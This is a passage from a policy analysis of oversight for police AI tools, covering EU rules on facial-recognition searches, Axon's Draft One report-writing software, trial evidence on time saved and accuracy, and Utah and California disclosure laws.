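The rules for recorded images would cover a detective who uploads a picture from a shop's security camera. Police must document each such search in the case file, show the entry to regulators on request and submit annual reports, though they may withhold sensitive operational details. They must also get approval from a court or similar authority within 48 hours, unless they are making the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. The detective's search would often qualify for this exception, which would make the case file entry one of the main safeguards. The act does not specify how detailed the entry must be or require a supervisor to read it.

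The software must also keep its own log of when each use started and ended, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. Regulators could check the case files against this log.

The duties for recorded images were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. Police forces that already have a system in service by then will have until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. A force that starts counting its searches now would have at least a year of figures from before the duty begins, a baseline that Virginia lacks.

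## Police reports drafted by AI

The FBI's developers were exploring software to help staff write their reasons for searches. Many American police officers already have similar software for incident reports, in which they explain why they stopped, searched or used force against someone. The best-known product is Draft One, which Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, announced in April 2024.

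After an encounter, Axon's system transcribes the audio from the officer's camera. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether anyone was arrested. A language model then turns the transcript into a narrative, following instructions from Axon that the officer and the department cannot see. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports that a typical draft covers the background, the officer's actions, the suspect's reactions and the basis for suspicion. The officer edits the text, confirms that it is accurate and submits it.

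When AI drafts a police report, it also drafts the officer's justification. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, said in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026) that "writing is the act of thinking". Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, added that writing makes investigators take stock of what they know and how they know it. The Justice Department's lawyers thought typed reasons had a similar effect on FBI searches. An officer who struggles to explain one stop may hesitate before making another like it, but editing a fluent draft might not produce that struggle.

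A draft made from a recording could give a reviewer a fuller account than a tired officer would write at the end of a shift. An Oklahoma City sergeant, Matt Gilmore, told the Associated Press (2024) about a draft that included a fact he did not remember hearing.

An AI-drafted report can also mislead by including details the officer didn't know, because the legality of a stop depends on what the officer knew at the time. Suppose a camera picks up a radio message that the suspect wore a red jacket, but the officer doesn't hear it and stops a man in a red jacket for no good reason. If the draft includes the message and the officer leaves it in, the report will wrongly suggest that the message was a basis for the stop.

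### What the audio leaves out

Officers often stop people because of something they saw, such as a bulge under a coat. Draft One worked from the audio alone when researchers tested it in 2024, so it could not include the bulge unless someone mentioned it aloud. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, had the same problem in their trial.

Axon tells the model to leave a marked blank where a needed detail is missing. An officer can fill the blank from memory or avoid it by saying more during the encounter. The officers in Adams and Barter's trial learned to describe their actions and observations aloud for the camera. This could strengthen a justification rule, because the officer would give a reason at the scene, sometimes before knowing the outcome, and a reviewer could hear it on the recording. But officers could also learn to say things just to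 get them into the report, and a shout of "he's reaching" would go into the transcript whether or not the man had moved.

### The Manchester trial

Axon promoted Draft One with a Fort Collins, Colorado, police department's testimonial that the software cut report-writing time by 82%. Adams, Barter and colleagues tested whether it saved time in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter was a police lieutenant. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the software and 43 to write reports as usual. They measured the time between an officer opening and submitting each report, using logs from the department's records system.

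Across 755 reports, the software made no statistically significant difference to how long officers took to write them. In the main analysis, the AI group was about 30 minutes faster, but the 95% interval runs from 107 minutes faster to 48 minutes slower. Officers had probably left a few reports open for many hours. Among reports that took less than four hours, the control group averaged 51 minutes and the AI group took two minutes longer, with an interval from six minutes faster to ten minutes slower. An 82% saving on the control group's average would have been 42 minutes. A difference-in-differences analysis of 6,084 reports over a year also found no effect.

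One explanation is that the narrative is only part of the work. Officers must also enter details of every person and item of evidence, and many already used templates for common offences. Anchorage's police found that reading and correcting the drafts used up time the software had saved, and they dropped it after three months, according to EFF. Manchester did not buy it either.

In a survey after the trial, 48% of the officers who had used the software still said that it saved time (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025, *Writing at the speed of hype*). In the simple model of an operator's decision, the choice depends on the burden w that the officer expects, so a tool that only seems quicker could make officers more willing to do things that require a report.

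### Quality and errors

Adams and other researchers then asked 92 sergeants and more senior officers to judge 80 reports from the Manchester trial, 20 of them drafted with AI. The reviewers had approved reports for an average of 22 years. They did not know which reports involved AI, and they did no better than chance at identifying them.

The reviewers did not differ reliably in their overall quality ratings of the two kinds of report, but they rated the AI reports lower on accuracy. According to Adams's summary, quoted by the ACLU, the drop was roughly from the 50th to the 36th percentile. The evidence for this drop is moderate, since its p-value of 0.038 would not survive a strict correction for the six aspects of quality the researchers compared. All six estimates were negative, but they came from the same people reading the same reports, so they are not independent. The ratings also measure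 how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how well it matched the footage.

Reviewers rated the AI reports as less complete but approved about 22% of the reports in both groups. If supervisors in real departments do the same, the software could weaken reports without anyone sending more of them back.

Axon's own blind study was more favourable. In it, 24 outside experts each rated ten narratives, some drafted with the software and some written by officers alone. According to Adams and Barter's paper, the experts rated the narratives drafted with the software higher for terminology and coherence, and similarly for completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

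The reports in both Manchester studies date from 2024, when Draft One ran on GPT-4. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still can't report details that nobody said aloud. Audio is also most likely to be bad in the encounters that most need explaining. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested transcription software, not Draft One, on body camera footage. The software handled routine traffic stops well but repeated phrases or missed key details in chaotic scenes. The assessment covered only 20 transcripts. *From Weapons to Events* notes that developers and police have judged AI tools for body camera footage by whether officers accept the output and how much time it saves, not by whether it matches the evidence.

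Hertfordshire's police in Britain used an AI tool to turn recorded interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version invented details and produced statements that were harder to read than those written by officers. According to Adams's summary, using the tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. The force has since stopped using its AI transcription tool, according to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026).

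An error that an officer misses in an AI-drafted report may later change what the officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated report of it. Errors in such a report distorted people's memories and their view of the incident. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), reports that the two safeguards tested, including having people actively review the report, gave only partial protection. Officers who lived through an incident may remember it better than people who read about it, but they often testify months later, after rereading the report.

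### Safeguards that departments can adjust

Axon says officers cannot submit a draft without reviewing, editing and approving it. Besides the blanks, the software can insert errors for officers to find and require them to add a minimum amount of text. Planted errors are a sensible idea because they reveal careless reading, much as wrong prompts did in the flight simulator experiments.

However, each department's administrators control the settings, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*. The number of departments that have turned on the planted errors is not public, nor are the minimums they have set. In a July 2025 investigation, EFF found that officers can quickly delete the blanks instead of filling them in, and that a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against unread reports at least three times.

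Adams recommends a different process, in which the officer begins with notes, an outline or a spoken account, lets the software turn it into prose, and then edits every sentence. The officer would still do some of the work of composing a reason. Some products instead ask the officer questions, such as whether there were other witnesses. Adams knew of no evaluation of these prompts.

### Who keeps the first draft

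The best way to tell whether officers check the software's work would be to compare its draft with the report they sign. EFF found that this was impossible because Draft One did not store its drafts. Once an officer had copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window, the original was gone. An Axon product manager said this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

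Some departments could not say which reports involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months because it required a disclosure in each one and could search for the words "Draft One".

In Ars Technica's *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon replied that officers remain fully responsible for their reports and that the software mirrors the usual process, in which police keep only the final version. EFF answered that an officer's own rough draft has one author, whereas with Draft One a company's software writes the text and the officer then changes it. EFF's argument is stronger for anyone who wants to know where a justification came from, because if a report describes a "threatening gesture", readers need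 the first draft to tell whether the officer added those words.

Axon has since added an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" to the product, according to its *Draft One User Guide*, so departments can now keep the drafts. EFF's finding still applies to reports from before the change.

Two states have passed laws on AI-drafted reports.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 7 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
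| Disclosure | The report must contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content | The report must name each AI program and state that officers used AI |
| What the officer certifies | Having read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Having reviewed it, and that the facts are true and correct |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | The agency must keep it as long as the final report |
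| Audit trail | Not required | Must identify who used the AI and which recordings it used |

Utah's rules are in *S.B. 180*, and a bill introduced in 2026 proposed extending them to a wider range of AI tools. California's are in *Penal Code section 13663*, which the governor signed as Senate Bill 524 in October 2025.

California's law makes a comparison possible but does not require one. It also sets no specific penalty for an officer who signs a report without reading it. Adams regretted that the law does not cover Axon's hidden instructions, which shape every report. The law's definition of AI may leave another gap. It covers systems that draft reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so an officer who types notes into a general chatbot may fall outside the rule. That workaround would have less oversight than Draft One.

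A California department could use the drafts it has on file to measure how well its officers check them. Reviewers would watch the footage for a random sample of reports and mark the errors in each first draft. If they found 50 errors in the drafts and 20 remained in the signed reports, officers would have caught 60%. A low catch rate would suggest automation bias, and the department could test whether planting errors in drafts or raising the minimum amount officers must write themselves improved the rate.

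### Prosecutors, defence lawyers and police

Prosecutors, who depend on these reports, have reacted cautiously. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, said it would not accept AI-assisted narratives. Criminal Legal News reports that a Draft One report had placed an officer at a scene the officer never attended. The office said it was hopeful that such reports would become reliable. Other prosecutors have accepted the tools with conditions, and the district attorney in Santa Clara County, California, suggested that police disclose AI use in each report. Quinn's worst case is an officer under cross-examination who disowns a passage because the AI wrote it.

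The California Assembly's analysis of Senate Bill 524, sponsored by the state's public defenders, warns that officers may trust the software too much and review its drafts less critically. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), the law professor Andrew Ferguson argues that police reports shape decisions from detention to plea bargains and are often the only official account of an incident. A commentary republished by AM 920 The Answer says more than 95% of cases end in plea bargains, so a court may never test the report against the recording. Disclosure helps a defence lawyer ask for the footage, but that matters little if the client pleads guilty first.

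Police who support AI drafting mainly cite staff shortages. Departments in Michigan are considering the software for that reason, according to the Daily Press article *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Users also told the Justice Department's COPS Office that the reports are clearer and capture speech the officer missed. Judging by the Manchester evidence, the case that the software saves staff time is weak, although newer versions might do better.

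A Jotwell review of Ferguson's article makes a better argument for the software, which is that officers already reuse so much stock wording that many reports sound alike. If an officer was going to paste in stock phrases anyway, a machine's draft replaces little thought, and it may at least include what people said that day. Officers who now write careful accounts would lose the most, and department-wide averages could hide that loss.

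### Whether officers would act differently

No study has measured whether officers stop, search or use force more often when software drafts their reports. The simple model suggests they might. With the model's original numbers, a proper but minor use with b = 1.2 has a total burden of 1.5, so the officer skips it. If the software halves w to 0.5, the burden falls to 1 and the officer goes ahead, which reduces chilling. The weak use, with b = 3, would have a burden of 5.5, so the officer would still drop it.

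The second way is more worrying. Suppose polished wording also lowers the chance that a reviewer faults the weak use from 0.5 to 0.2. The weak use's burden on the officer is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.5, and the officer goes ahead. In this example, the harm comes from reviewers being easier to satisfy rather than from the time saved. Reviewers of the Manchester reports approved the AI ones as often as the others despite doubting their accuracy, which gives some reason for concern.

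A trial that assigns report-drafting software to officers at random could test whether it changes how often they stop, search or use force on people. Researchers would need to count stops from body camera footage in both groups, because officers who find reports less tedious may also record more of their stops. A large department could begin with stops and searches, which are easier to study than force because they happen far more often.
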